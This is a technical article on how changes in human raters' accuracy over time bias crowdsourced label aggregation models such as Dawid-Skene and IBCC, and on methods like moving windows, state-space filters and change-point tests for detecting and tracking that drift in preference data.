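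Medical simulations show how much a hidden shared factor can bias estimates. Keddie and colleagues simulated datasets of 500 patients, each given four blood tests and a culture test. The blood tests all worked better on some infected patients than on others, but the culture test was unaffected. A model that assumed independence underestimated the culture test's specificity, much as the one-coin model underestimates a steady rater's skill when the other raters' skill falls at the same time. The 95% intervals for the culture test's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulations.

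A test's sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it detects. In the simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, the 95% intervals for the two correlated tests' sensitivities contained the true values about 18% of the time overall, and about 5% of the time with 5,000 patients.

### What stale weights cost

Even a correct estimate of a rater's average accuracy gives the wrong weight for most of the campaign. If the other raters' accuracy is steady, the model correctly estimates an average of 0.75 for the rater who falls from 0.9 to 0.6. It then gives that rater a log-odds weight of 1.10 throughout, when the weight should be 2.20 in the first half and 0.41 in the second.

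Suppose that early in the campaign this rater votes for A and two peers with accuracies of 0.7 vote for B. The odds that A is better are 9 / (2.33 × 2.33), or 1.65 to 1, which is a probability of 0.62. The fixed model uses 3 instead of 9 for this rater's odds of being correct, which lowers the probability to 0.36, so it chooses B. If the same three people judge every comparison, this rater disagrees with both peers on 13% of first-half comparisons, and the fixed model's weight lowers the accuracy of first-half labels from 90% to 87%.

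In the second half, the same panel's labels are still as accurate as possible, because the two peers rightly outvote the tired rater. But the fixed model is overconfident when all three agree, giving a 94% probability that they are right when the true figure is 89%. The harm is greater when only the tired rater and one peer vote. The model then sides with the tired rater in every disagreement, because the stale weight of 1.10 exceeds the peer's 0.85, so the labels for these comparisons are right 60% of the time instead of 70%.

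Distorted averages can do more damage than out-of-date ones. In the example where one rater falls and another rises, the model gives the steady rater a weight of 1.95 and each of the others 0.85. The steady rater therefore outvotes the other two combined, and the labels are right 80% of the time. They would be right 88% of the time with a simple majority and 90% with up-to-date weights. With the true averages of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.80, the weighted vote would have matched the majority, so the covariance causes the whole loss of almost eight points.

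When both raters' skill falls at the same time, the weights do no harm at first. But in the second half, the two tired raters can still outvote the steady one, so the labels are right 74% of the time, compared with 80% from following the steady rater alone.

A model that assumes judges make errors independently can choose the wrong label even when it is given each judge's true accuracy. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example of this in which two of three AI judges share errors.

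Beskorovainyi (2026) measured how much good weights can help when skills don't change, in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*. He simulated twelve raters, five of them accurate, five mediocre and two wrong more often than right. Dawid-Skene labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority labels. With three votes per item, the best text classifier scored 0.973 after training on Dawid-Skene labels, 0.956 on majority labels and 0.997 on clean labels, where 1 is perfect. If skills drift, a project could lose some of this advantage, or all of it, as in the example where the steady rater decides everything.

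### Scored against whoever was there

Real raters seldom overlap evenly, because they join late, leave early, take holidays and work in bursts. The method of Bonald and Combes computes each pair's agreement rate only from items that both raters judged. If skill changes, each rate therefore reflects the period when both were working, and different pairs can cover different periods. The method combines these rates as if they all described the same fixed skills.

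Suppose, as before, that the accuracy of two long-serving raters falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and that a colleague works beside them with a steady accuracy of 0.80. The fixed-skill model's estimate of the colleague's accuracy depends on when the colleague worked.

| When the colleague worked | Rescaled agreement with each long-serving rater | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First half only | 0.48 | 0.91 |
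| Both halves | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Second half only | 0.12 | 0.60 |

Over the whole campaign, the long-serving raters agree with each other at a rescaled rate of 0.34, which gives each of them an estimated skill of √0.34, or 0.58. The model estimates a colleague's skill by dividing the colleague's rescaled rate of agreement with them by 0.58. By the second half, the long-serving raters have become careless, so a newcomer who arrives then rarely agrees with them. The model still divides by their average skill over the campaign, so it underestimates the newcomer's skill.

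A rater's average accuracy also depends on how their workload is spread over time. If their accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.6 halfway through and they cast four-fifths of their votes in the second half, the average over all their votes is 0.66. If they had cast the same number each week, it would be 0.75.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) covers a related problem where some votes are more likely than others to enter the dataset. In its simulations, the accuracy of majority labels depended strongly on whether those votes were also more likely to be right. Its method gives those votes less weight. This could balance a rater's busy and quiet weeks, but it would not change which colleagues the rater worked with.

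### When the comparisons change and the rater does not

Bonald and Combes (2016) point out in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* that the type of data can also change over time, which changes a rater's accuracy even if the rater judges exactly as before.

Training on human feedback can lower raters' accuracy even if their attention, ability and standards stay the same. Early on, the model being trained may write one good response and one poor one, and the choice is easy. If training works, poor responses become rarer, and raters increasingly choose between two good ones. Suppose raters vote according to the Bradley-Terry formula and the typical gap in quality halves, from 2 to 1. Their accuracy then falls from 0.88 to 0.73.

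To a fixed-skill model, harder comparisons look the same as raters who all tire together, but they affect the labels less. Under Bradley-Terry, a vote's log-odds weight equals the gap in quality between the two responses. When that gap halves, every rater's weight halves too, so their relative influence is unchanged and the weighted vote picks the same winner as before. But a model fitted to the whole campaign is overconfident on the harder comparisons. It gives a probability of almost 99% that three raters who agree are right, when they are right 95% of the time.

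The mistake becomes serious when raters also leave and join. Suppose one rater leaves halfway through and an equally able one then joins. With two raters who stayed throughout as the reference pair, the three-rater formula gives the one who left an accuracy of 0.96 and the one who joined 0.67. Their weights are 3.19 and 0.71. Bonuses or dismissals based on those scores would favor raters who worked when the comparisons were easy.

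A change of subject has a similar effect. If a project moved from code to essays, the skill of a programmer who judges code much better than essays would seem to drop sharply.

Variation in difficulty produces the covariance term even when skill has no trend. If every rater is right on 90% of the easy comparisons and 60% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common every week, the model estimates each rater's accuracy as 0.79 instead of 0.75. The arithmetic is the same as for raters who tire together. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) acknowledges that varying difficulty correlates raters' errors, but describes the correlation as small and reports that its methods remained useful in real cases. The correlation is a greater concern when raters judge both gibberish and near-ties.

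### When a fixed model is good enough

Small changes in skill barely affect the estimate, because the covariance depends on the product of two raters' changes. If both changes are a fifth as large, the covariance is a twenty-fifth as large. For example, if two raters' accuracy falls together from 0.80 to 0.74, the model estimates 0.772, while their average accuracy is 0.770. A fixed-skill model is therefore adequate for most people checking pictures, whose accuracy typically moved by about three points over months. Keddie and colleagues likewise found that the bias shrank as the hidden factor varied less.

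Larger changes in skill have little effect on the estimates of average accuracy if they are unrelated across a large pool of raters, because positive and negative covariances largely cancel. In an extreme example from their streaming paper, Bonald and Combes simulated ten raters whose accuracies rise and fall in a regular wave between 0.5 and 1, with the peaks evenly spaced. Every rater's average is 0.75, and a fixed-skill model would estimate all of them at about 0.74. But it would give them equal weights, even though at any moment at least one rater has an accuracy above 98% and another is barely better than chance.

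Many votes per item limit the damage from such weights. Li and Yu proved a ceiling on the error rate that holds for any choice of weights, good or bad. For two options, when every rater votes and t is not negative, it is

error rate ≤ exp(−t² / 2), where t = Σ w_j s_j / √(Σ w_j²)

Here w_j is the weight the project uses and s_j is the rater's actual rescaled skill at the time. Suppose half of a panel now has skill 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and the halves later swap, so a fixed-skill model weights all the raters equally. With n raters, t² is then 0.25n, compared with 0.34n for the weights that minimize the ceiling. By this measure, using the outdated weights is equivalent to losing about a quarter of the panel.

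With 20 votes, the upper bound on the error rate is 8% for equal weights and 3% for the best weights. With 40 votes, the bound for equal weights is below 1%. Actual error rates are lower than these bounds, but few feedback projects buy that many votes per comparison.

### Looking for change in a fixed fit

The most direct check is to divide the campaign into periods and fit the model to each one. In both of the two-half examples, applying the three-rater formula to each half separately recovers every rater's accuracy exactly. In the example where two raters' accuracy falls together, their raw agreement with each other drops from 82% to 52%. With about 18 shared comparisons in each half, that drop is twice its standard error.

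Checking a single pair of raters can miss a change in skill. If one rater gets worse while the other improves, they agree 58% of the time in both halves. But their agreement with the steady rater changes, from 74% to 56% for the one who gets worse and from 56% to 74% for the one who improves.

Shorter periods can reveal briefer changes, but each contains fewer votes. For three raters with accuracies of 0.8 and 400 shared comparisons, dividing the campaign into quarters doubles the standard error of each rater's estimated accuracy from about 0.03 to 0.06. The difference between two quarters then has a standard error of about 0.085, so a rater's accuracy would have to change by about 17 percentage points before the change could be distinguished from chance.

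Another check uses the time between votes on the same comparison. Under a fixed-skill model, two raters agree equally often whether they voted on the same day or three months apart. If both raters' skill falls, they agree 67% of the time when they vote in the same half of the campaign and 58% when they vote in different halves. If one rater's skill falls and the other's rises, the two figures are reversed. Whether agreement is higher within halves or between them therefore gives the sign of the covariance.

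This check works only if some comparisons collect votes over a long period, but many projects gather all the votes on an item within days. If votes arrive at random times, chosen separately for each rater, the covariance between skills disappears and the fixed model returns each rater's true average. The check can also help separate drift from difficulty, because a close comparison remains close when people vote on it months later, while fatigue across the pool should lower agreement on old and new comparisons alike.

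Without dates, researchers can still look for signs of dependence in the overall agreement rates. This takes at least four raters, since three always fit perfectly. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes estimating each rater's accuracy from different trios and comparing the results. In its experiments with four classifiers, the estimates were consistent when errors were nearly uncorrelated and inconsistent when the correlations were large.

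Suppose two raters fall from 0.9 to 0.6 and two others stay at 0.80. A trio that contains both falling raters puts each of them at 0.79, while a trio with one of them and both steady raters gives the correct average of 0.75. An equivalent test uses products of agreement rates. If all four skills are fixed and errors are independent, then

c_12 × c_34 = c_13 × c_24

When the skill of raters 1 and 2 falls together, the left side is 0.122 and the right side is 0.090. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) developed methods for detecting strong dependence without labels. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) uses differences between products like these two to identify which classifiers belong to the same dependent group.

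Without the date of each vote, the test requires all four raters to judge roughly 850 of the same comparisons before the gap between the two sides reaches twice its standard error. With dates, it requires about 18 shared comparisons per half from one pair of raters.

Residuals, the differences between observed and predicted agreement, can mislead here as they do with other shared errors. For these four raters, a least-squares fit gives:

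| Pair | Observed agreement | Predicted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both falling | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| Both steady | 68.0% | 66.4% |
| One of each | 65.0% | 65.8% |

The two steady raters look about as suspicious as the two who changed. Okkaoglu and colleagues found the same kind of confusion in most but not all of their simulations. When the two independent tests were right 90% of the time and the two correlated tests 60%, the check identified the correlated pair in every dataset. The independent pair then agreed most often, and the model fitted that pair correctly instead of distorting its estimates to explain the correlated pair. A project with a few strong, steady raters may therefore get more useful residuals than one whose best raters are the ones who change.

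Dates also help distinguish the falling pair from the steady pair. The falling pair agrees 17 percentage points more often than the fixed model predicts in the first half, and 13 points less often in the second half. The steady pair stays within two points of the model's prediction in both halves.

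## Models that let skill change over time

The simplest way to handle changes in skill is to estimate each rater's current skill from only their last n votes, called a moving window. Luck has a large effect on the estimate if n is small, but a large n includes votes from when the rater's skill was different.

To see how this works out, suppose at first that the project knows whether each vote was right. Suppose also that skill follows a random walk, moving up or down by a small random amount after every vote. If those steps have variance q, the expected squared error of the window's average, as an estimate of current skill, is about

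p(1 − p) / n + qn / 3

The first part comes from luck and the second from outdated votes. Their sum is smallest when n is √(3p(1 − p) / q). For a rater who is right about 80% of the time and whose skill typically changes by 0.1 over 1,000 votes, q is 0.1² / 1,000, or 0.00001, and the best window is about 220 votes.

| Votes in the window | Typical error from luck | Typical error from outdated votes | Combined |
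|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.058 |
| 220 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.058 | 0.059 |

Even with the best window, the error is almost 0.04. If skill changed half as fast, the best window would be about 440 votes and the error would be 0.027. A rater with fewer votes than the best window has none old enough to discard, so at either rate of change, a plain average is the best choice for anyone with fewer than 220 votes.

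Exponential forgetting replaces the window's sharp edge with a gradual fade. Each vote loses a fixed share of its weight whenever the rater casts a new one. In the example the best share is about 0.8%, which halves a vote's weight after 88 newer votes and gives a typical error of 0.036. It is also easy to add to a Dawid-Skene model. In the skill update, the average probability that a rater's votes are right becomes a weighted average:

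current skill = Σ λ^k P(the vote cast k votes ago was right) / Σ λ^k

With λ = 1 nothing fades and this is the ordinary update. With λ = 0.992 it forgets at the rate just described.

Both methods need more votes when the project has no answer key. Suppose the only evidence about the rater is agreement with one colleague, whose accuracy is steady and known to be 0.8. Each shared comparison then gives about a quarter as much information as a vote with a known answer. The best window grows to about 430 shared comparisons, and the error rises to 0.05. If the colleague's accuracy also changes, some of that change will appear in the estimate as a change in the rater's accuracy.

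### Spreading gold questions over time

A few gold questions can help, and their timing matters if skill changes. In *Modeling Temporal Crowd Work Quality with Limited Supervision*, Jung and Lease (2015) tried to predict whether a person's next judgement would be right. They used data from 49 people who had judged the relevance of web pages, with an average of 134 judgements each. They trained every model on a person's first ten judgements and the right answers to them. They then either gave the model more right answers immediately or spread them over the rest of the person's work.

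With 15 known answers per person, spreading them out gave 58.6% correct predictions, compared with 56.1% for using them all at the start. With 25 or more, the two schedules differed by less than a percentage point. Spreading tended to help most for people whose pattern of right and wrong answers varied most over time. A model given every answer reached 80.7%.

Jung and Lease also used the judgements between gold questions. They entered each one in the training data twice, once as right and once as wrong, with weights based on a cautious estimate of the person's accuracy. The weights shrank to a half, a third, a quarter and so on as judgements got further from the last gold question. With 15 gold answers spread out, this raised correct predictions from 58.6% to 61.8%. One more gold answer typically added between half a percentage point and one point. The judgements came from real people, but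 the study measured how well the models predicted those judgements, not how much people's skill had changed.

### Skill as a hidden path

A window gives a vote full weight until the vote drops out. A state-space model instead describes how skill changes, and that description determines how much an old vote counts. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (Fearnhead and Künsch, 2017) explains the general form. A hidden state changes over time, its next value depends only on its current one, and the modeler specifies both how the state changes and how it produces the data. Here the hidden state is a rater's skill and the data are votes.

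After each new vote, the model first widens its range of plausible skill levels for the rater, because the rater's skill may have changed since the last vote. It then applies Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the skill levels that make the new vote likely.

Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, do this with a variant of the particle filter. A particle filter represents uncertainty about a rater by a set of guesses, called particles. Suppose four particles put a rater's accuracy at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, for an average of 0.75, and the rater then votes for A. If the other raters' votes put the probability of A at 90%, a particle with accuracy x gets the weight

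0.9x + 0.1(1 − x)

The weights are 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.82, and the weighted average rises to 0.764. If the rater had voted for B, the weights would decrease from first to last and the average would fall to 0.717. The filter then draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights and moves each by a small random amount before the next vote. A real filter would use hundreds or thousands of particles.

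Donmez and her co-authors use the skill estimates to choose whom to ask next. Their method beat a baseline that asked everyone about every item and took the majority vote, and it tracked raters' true accuracy "quite well". It has no gold answers, so it has to infer the correct answers from the raters' votes while their skills change. The method assumes that every rater is better than chance, which rules out the mirror-image solution, where every answer is flipped and every rater is worse than chance.

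Jung and colleagues point out that this work relies entirely on simulation and fixes the parameters of the random walk instead of learning them from the votes. The work shows that a filter can track changing skill, but it provides little evidence about whether human skill changes that way.

Asking only the best raters can also leave skill estimates out of date. A rater who has one bad afternoon may receive no more work, and then no new votes can show that the rater has recovered. Mou and colleagues describe the same risk in their system and suggest sending an occasional request to keep the estimate current.

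*A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) presents a simpler model that handles items one at a time. It estimates an item's answer from the workers' current quality scores, updates those scores, and moves to the next item. The method is fast because it needs only one pass through the data. But each step estimates only the current item's answer, so poor starting scores make the early labels less accurate, and later votes don't correct them.

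### Confusion matrices that move

Dynamic IBCC applies the state-space idea to the whole confusion matrix. Simpson and colleagues introduced it in the same paper that tested the static model on supernovae. Each entry in a rater's matrix follows its own random walk, which takes one step each time the rater votes.

One entry is the probability π that a rater votes A when A is better. The model uses its log-odds, η = log(π / (1 − π)), because log-odds can take any value while π stays between 0 and 1. The model also stores a variance, r, which measures the uncertainty about η. When the rater votes on a comparison where A is better, the update has four steps.

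1. Allow for change. Leave η as it is and increase r by q, the variance of one step of the random walk.
2. Express the estimate as imaginary past votes, with α = (1 + e^η) / r votes for A and β = (1 + e^(−η)) / r votes for B.
3. Add the new vote to α or β.
4. Convert back, with η = log(α / β) and r = 1/α + 1/β.

A larger q leaves fewer imaginary votes after step 2, so the new vote has more influence. In this way q acts as a forgetting factor. But where exponential forgetting uses one fixed rate, dynamic IBCC recalculates q after every vote:

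q = max(u_after − u_before, 0), where u = π(1 − π)

u is largest when π is 0.5, so q is positive only when a vote makes the rater look more random. Suppose the estimate starts with 16 imaginary votes for A and 4 for B, so π is 0.80. A vote for B changes the counts to 16 and 5, which lowers π to 0.76 and raises u from 0.160 to 0.181. q is the increase in u, 0.021, so the next update begins by shrinking the 21 imaginary votes to 19.4. A vote for A would have raised π to 0.81 and left q at zero, so the model would have kept all 21.

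When the right answers are unknown, the model alternates between estimating answers and estimating skills, and counts votes fractionally, as static IBCC does. To update the skills, it applies the four steps above to each rater's votes from first to last, then works backwards so that later votes also inform earlier estimates. It then recalculates the answers, using each rater's matrix as it stood when that rater voted on the item. The answers used to judge a rater still depend on the other raters' votes, the prior and any gold questions, so the method cannot easily follow a change that the whole pool shares.

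The model measures time in votes rather than days. A rater's first vote after a month's holiday is therefore one step after their previous vote, as it would be without the break. A project that records when votes are cast could make q larger after a long gap.

### Testing the moving matrices

Simpson (2014), in *Combined Decision Making with Multiple Agents*, tested dynamic IBCC on simulated raters, which were small statistical models given noisy data. Fifteen raters classified 1,000 items into two categories, and the method received the right answers to only 25 items. At any moment each rater was either informative, with an average accuracy of about 85%, or guessing. Three were informative at the start. There were three experiments. In the first, no rater changed. The other two experiments each had 15 changes at random points, which were instant in one and spread over 100 items in the other.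 Simpson repeated each experiment on 25 datasets and scored the methods by the area under the curve, as in the supernova test.

| Method | No changes | Sudden changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the votes | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| Weighted sum, with weights updated in sequence | 0.966 | 0.889 | 0.928 |
| Static IBCC | 1.000 | 0.853 | 0.911 |
| Dynamic IBCC | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

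Dynamic IBCC did as well as static IBCC when raters' skills were fixed. Static IBCC was perfect in that case but did worse than a plain average when skills changed suddenly. The sudden changes were a severe test, since a rater who switches between 85% accuracy and guessing changes far more than most people in the studies of long campaigns.

The estimated matrices registered declines quickly but spread improvements over hundreds of items, because q is zero while a rater improves, and the old votes from the guessing period keep their full weight. The method would therefore take longer to raise the weight of a newly trained rater than to lower that of a tired one. It also underestimated the accuracy of raters who were informative for only about 200 items before they went back to guessing, because there were too few votes to learn the new level. When Simpson tried a fixed q of 0.005, the estimates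 fluctuated more during stable periods, and gradual improvements showed up too early and looked sudden.

When Simpson repeated the supernova experiments, which used real votes, dynamic IBCC was only slightly more accurate than the static version. The static version had already scored 0.98 in the earlier paper, which left little room for improvement.

Simpson and colleagues had also plotted the matrices of four volunteers, each of whom had classified more than 20,000 candidates. The first volunteer's matrix drifted a little early on and then fluctuated. The second volunteer gave the highest score steadily less often, whether or not the candidate was a real supernova. The third volunteer's matrix changed sharply late in the record and then returned almost to its earlier values. The fourth volunteer's matrix changed suddenly and stayed at its new values.

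These paths are estimates, and no separate test confirmed that the volunteers changed in these ways. According to the paper, the earliest movement may only be the estimate moving away from its prior, and a run of easy images can cause small fluctuations. The paper describes the long trends as better evidence of real change, but a change in what the volunteers saw could also produce them.

When a rater votes twice on the same item, static IBCC counts only one of the votes, because the second probably repeats the first. Simpson and colleagues suggest that the dynamic model might count both if many other votes come between them, but they don't work out how many would be enough.

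### Skill that returns to a level

A random walk has no normal level to return to. That may suit a shift of standard, but a rater who tires in the afternoon usually recovers by morning. Jung and colleagues therefore use a more general model:

x_t = c + φx_(t−1) + noise, with P(vote t is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_t))

Setting c = 0 and φ = 1 gives the random walk. If φ is between −1 and 1, x keeps returning to c / (1 − φ). With c = 0.1 and φ = 0.9, that level is 1, an accuracy of 73%. A rater who starts at x = −1 is right 27% of the time at first, then 31%, then 35%, rising towards 73%. A negative φ describes someone who alternates between right and wrong answers.

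With φ = 0.9, x moves halfway back to its normal level in about seven votes, so this setting describes good and bad streaks within a session. For a change to take 500 votes to fade by half, φ needs to be 0.9986. The people in this study had made too few judgements for this value to be distinguished from a random walk.

Jung and colleagues trained the model on each person's first ten judgements and then predicted, one at a time, whether the next would be right. The baseline used the person's accuracy so far. On a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the time-series model did better for all but seven people. Its confidence levels were also more useful. Discarding predictions with a probability between 25% and 75% raised its average accuracy from 0.65 to 0.82, but did not improve the baseline's.

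They also used the predictions to improve the labels. Labels produced with the time-series model matched the experts 79% of the time, compared with 71% for the baseline and 59% for the original labels. Both methods skipped cases where the prediction was uncertain, which may explain part of the gain over the original labels.

All of this relied on expert answers to every item, so the model did not have to estimate the true answers from agreement among raters. As Jung and Lease observe, a project that had expert answers to every item would hardly need the raters' votes. To use the model on preference data, a project would have to replace "right" and "wrong" with probabilities from a Dawid-Skene model, which would add noise to a sequence that is already hard to interpret.

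### Severity, practice and fatigue

Educational testing has a long history with the same problem, because examiners who mark essays can become stricter or more lenient over a marking season. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model. For neighbouring marks k − 1 and k, it sets

log(P(mark k) / P(mark k − 1)) = ability of the student − difficulty of the task − severity of the rater − threshold for mark k

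Masaki Uto extended this model so that each rater has a separate severity in each period, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the severity in the period before. Severity therefore follows a random walk, as accuracy did in the earlier random-walk model. If the right-hand side is 1 on a pass-or-fail question, the student has a 73% chance of passing. If the rater's severity rises by 0.5, that chance falls to 62%. Uto tested the method on simulated and real marks.

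In these models, students' abilities replace the latent answers, and they can be estimated because raters mark some of the same work. If two raters mark the same essays and only one becomes stricter, the change shows up in the difference between their marks. Even when abilities are known, it takes about 100 pass-or-fail marks near the borderline to estimate one rater's severity in one period to within 0.2. Linking neighbouring periods reduces the number of marks needed, because a rater's severity in March is evidence about their severity in April.

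For human feedback, severity matters most when raters score responses one at a time. In a side-by-side comparison, a rater who has become stricter about both responses will usually still prefer the same one, but will more often choose options like "neither is valid".

Other models specify the shape of the change in advance. Mou and colleagues use three such curves for simulated experts. One is a straight decline. Another follows the power law of practice, a classic finding that people improve quickly at first and then more slowly:

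p_t = p_∞ − (p_∞ − p_start) t^(−c)

With their settings, accuracy starts at 0.65 and approaches 1, reaching 0.94 by the tenth step. The last curve comes from a 2026 model by Zhang and colleagues, in which accuracy depends on how much work the person has already done. Accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.99 during a short warm-up and then declines towards 0.60.

Fitting a curve takes fewer votes than fitting a free path because a curve has only a few unknowns. If accuracy is about 0.8 and changes in a straight line, a project can use 1,000 votes with known answers to estimate the total change with a standard error of 0.044, which is small enough to detect a change of 0.1 more often than not. But a fitted straight line would show almost no change for a rater who improved for 500 votes and then declined to the starting point.

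A model of forgetting needs a curve that relates accuracy to the number of days elapsed. For example, accuracy could fall from 0.90 towards 0.70 during a break and cover 63% of that distance in 30 days, so a rater would return from a month off at 0.77. Fitting this curve requires dates and several breaks of different lengths. If raters also practise between breaks, the model has to separate the effect of practice from that of forgetting.

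Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, model the quality of a worker's labels as depending on the worker's attention, which varies over time. They use a variant of EM to estimate attention and the right answers together, and they also estimate how many tasks suit each worker.

Some models use time without letting skill change. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2016) uses the number of seconds a worker spends on a task to identify careless answers, but it gives each worker a single, fixed confusion matrix. If a worker gradually begins to rush, the timings of individual votes may show it, but the model doesn't describe the trend.

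### Sudden changes and later votes

If skill is modeled as a random walk with small steps, the estimates adjust slowly to a sudden collapse in a rater's skill. Larger steps would make them adjust faster, but would also make the estimates for steady raters noisier. When sudden changes are likely, analysts can instead test for a change-point, a moment at which skill moves from one level to another.

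A standard way to do this, known as CUSUM, keeps a running score. To detect a drop from 0.8 to 0.6, the score goes up by log(0.4 / 0.2), or 0.69, for each wrong vote and down by 0.29 for each right one, but never below zero. While the rater is still at 0.8, the score tends to fall. After a drop to 0.6, it rises by about 0.10 per vote on average.

If the alarm sounds when the score reaches 9.2, false alarms will be at least 10,000 votes apart on average, and the test will take roughly 90 votes to detect a real drop. A pool that casts a million votes a week could still produce up to 100 false alarms a week. Detection takes longer without an answer key. A test based on agreement with one steady colleague who is right 80% of the time needs about 290 shared comparisons, and an alarm does not show which of the two raters has changed.

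Any method that works during the campaign has such a delay, because it can use only the votes cast so far. Statisticians call this filtering. Smoothing also uses later votes. If a rater's skill drops sharply at vote 500 and the method detects the drop at vote 590, a filter will have given too much weight to the 90 votes in between. A smoother can lower the weight of those votes afterward.

Smoothing helps considerably even when skill changes gradually. In the random-walk example at the start, the best filter has a typical error of about 0.036. Combining its estimate with an equally good one from later votes cuts the error to 0.025, except near the beginning and end of a rater's record.

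A project that decides each morning who should judge the difficult comparisons needs a filter, because it has no later votes to use. A project that weights a finished dataset before training a reward model does have later votes, so it should smooth. Dynamic IBCC smooths with a backward pass, though this can blur a sharp change in skill. In Simpson's simulations, evidence from raters' good periods affected the estimates for earlier periods when they were guessing, which partly explains why improvements looked so gradual.

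### Learning the pattern of change from history

All these models require someone to choose how skill changes over time. Mou and colleagues instead use a neural network to learn this from records of past performance. Their system classifies items itself but can defer to a human expert when the expert is more likely to be right. Standard systems of this kind assume that the expert's accuracy is fixed. One version of Mou and colleagues' system learns a separate rule for each position in a sequence of items. The other uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from item to item and takes as input the latest available result on whether the expert was right.

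The main test used simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real workers from CIFAR-10H, the photograph-sorting dataset. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the system and expert together classified correctly.

| Worker that the expert imitates | Standard system | Separate rule for each position | Recurrent network | Recurrent network without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
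| Collapsed after about 120 photographs | 90.4 | 93.8 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| Had a short lapse and recovered | 91.5 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Improved, then declined | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

Both versions helped, but hardly any of the gain came from observing the expert. The simulated expert's skill followed the same curve in training and testing, so the network could infer most of what it needed from the position in the sequence. A human feedback project can't know in advance how a rater's accuracy will change. Observing the expert mattered more when the researchers added a temporary drop in skill that the network had not seen in training, contributing up to 0.58 percentage points for the worker whose skill collapsed.

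In a replay of the three workers' actual answers, the recurrent network beat the standard system by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points. Each worker gave only 200 answers, so the smallest gain could be due to chance. The training curves came from the same answers, so the replay tests whether the method still works when some photographs are harder than others, but not whether it can predict new behaviour.

The gains in a test on chest X-rays need more caution because Mou and colleagues amplified the drift in accuracy. They took the pattern of a working week from the study of trainee radiologists' reports and scaled it to a realistic range of accuracy, but drift of that size was too small to change which cases the system should defer. After they amplified it, the area under the curve rose from 0.792 to about 0.837 in one group and from 0.774 to about 0.807 in another. In a test on hate speech with the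 three invented curves, the recurrent network gained 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.

This method depends entirely on known answers. In training, the network receives feedback at every step on whether the expert was right, and each simulated expert supplied answers for about 900 sequences of 50 photographs. In use, it receives that feedback only for items that it deferred to the expert and that someone later verified. In the photograph test, giving feedback every ten items instead of immediately reduced performance by at most 0.2 points. For preference data, a project could use agreement with other raters in place of verification, but Mou and colleagues did not test that.

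### Too few votes per rater

Researchers have been slow to build changing skill into models for preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that research on rater bias has concentrated on relatively stable characteristics, and they propose extending it to changes within a rater. The 2026 method by Huang and colleagues still gives each rater a single reliability score. On MultiPref, the scores average 0.646, and most lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Some raters score below 0.4, mainly because they cast too few votes for a stable estimate.

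If estimates of a single skill score per rater are already unstable, estimates of how each rater's skill changes over time will be worse. With 32 votes per rater, roughly the average in HelpSteer3-Preference, the difference in accuracy between the first and second halves of a rater's votes has a standard error of 0.14, even if every right answer is known. Only the busiest raters cast enough votes to estimate their changes in skill individually, though they may also cast most of the votes.

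For all but the busiest raters, a project could estimate patterns that many raters share, such as the effect of a third hour without a break. With 200,000 votes, half from early in a session and half from late, the average difference in accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.002 if the right answers were known. The average would hide a rater who improves while others tire. A hierarchical model could start each rater's estimate from the shared pattern and let the busiest raters' estimates move away from it as their votes accumulate.

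## Changes that agreement cannot detect, and the checks that can

Suppose a pool of raters is right on 85% of comparisons at the start of a campaign and on 71% six months later. Whether the votes show this drop in accuracy depends on how the raters changed.

If each rater makes more mistakes, independently of the others, agreement between two raters falls from 74.5% of comparisons to 58.8%. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to the later votes then correctly estimates each rater's accuracy at 0.71. Harder comparisons could produce the same votes.

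Now suppose that the raters stay as careful as before, but all come to apply a new standard that picks the same winner as the original on 80% of comparisons. They apply it with an accuracy of 0.85. A vote matches the original standard if the two standards agree and the rater judges correctly, or if they differ and the rater slips:

0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.71

The raters still agree with one another 74.5% of the time, so the model still estimates their accuracy at 0.85.

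| | Agreement between two raters | Estimated accuracy | Accuracy on the original standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 74.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Each rater makes more mistakes | 58.8% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons get harder | 58.8% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| All raters adopt the new standard | 74.5% | 0.85 | 0.71 |

### Why the votes look the same

Nothing in a Dawid-Skene model ties the latent answer to the project's guidelines. Before the change, the probability of a set of votes y_1, …, y_n on one comparison is

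Σ_k P(original answer = k) ∏_j θ_j(k, y_j)

After the change it is

Σ_k P(new answer = k) ∏_j θ_j(k, y_j)

The confusion matrices θ_j are the same in both formulas, because the raters follow the new standard as accurately as they followed the old one. The answer frequencies are also the same if the project shows the two responses in random order, since A is then the better one half the time under any standard. The two sums are therefore equal, and every table of votes is as likely after the change as before it. No calculation that uses only the votes can detect the change, whether by a three-rater formula, a moving window or a change-point test.

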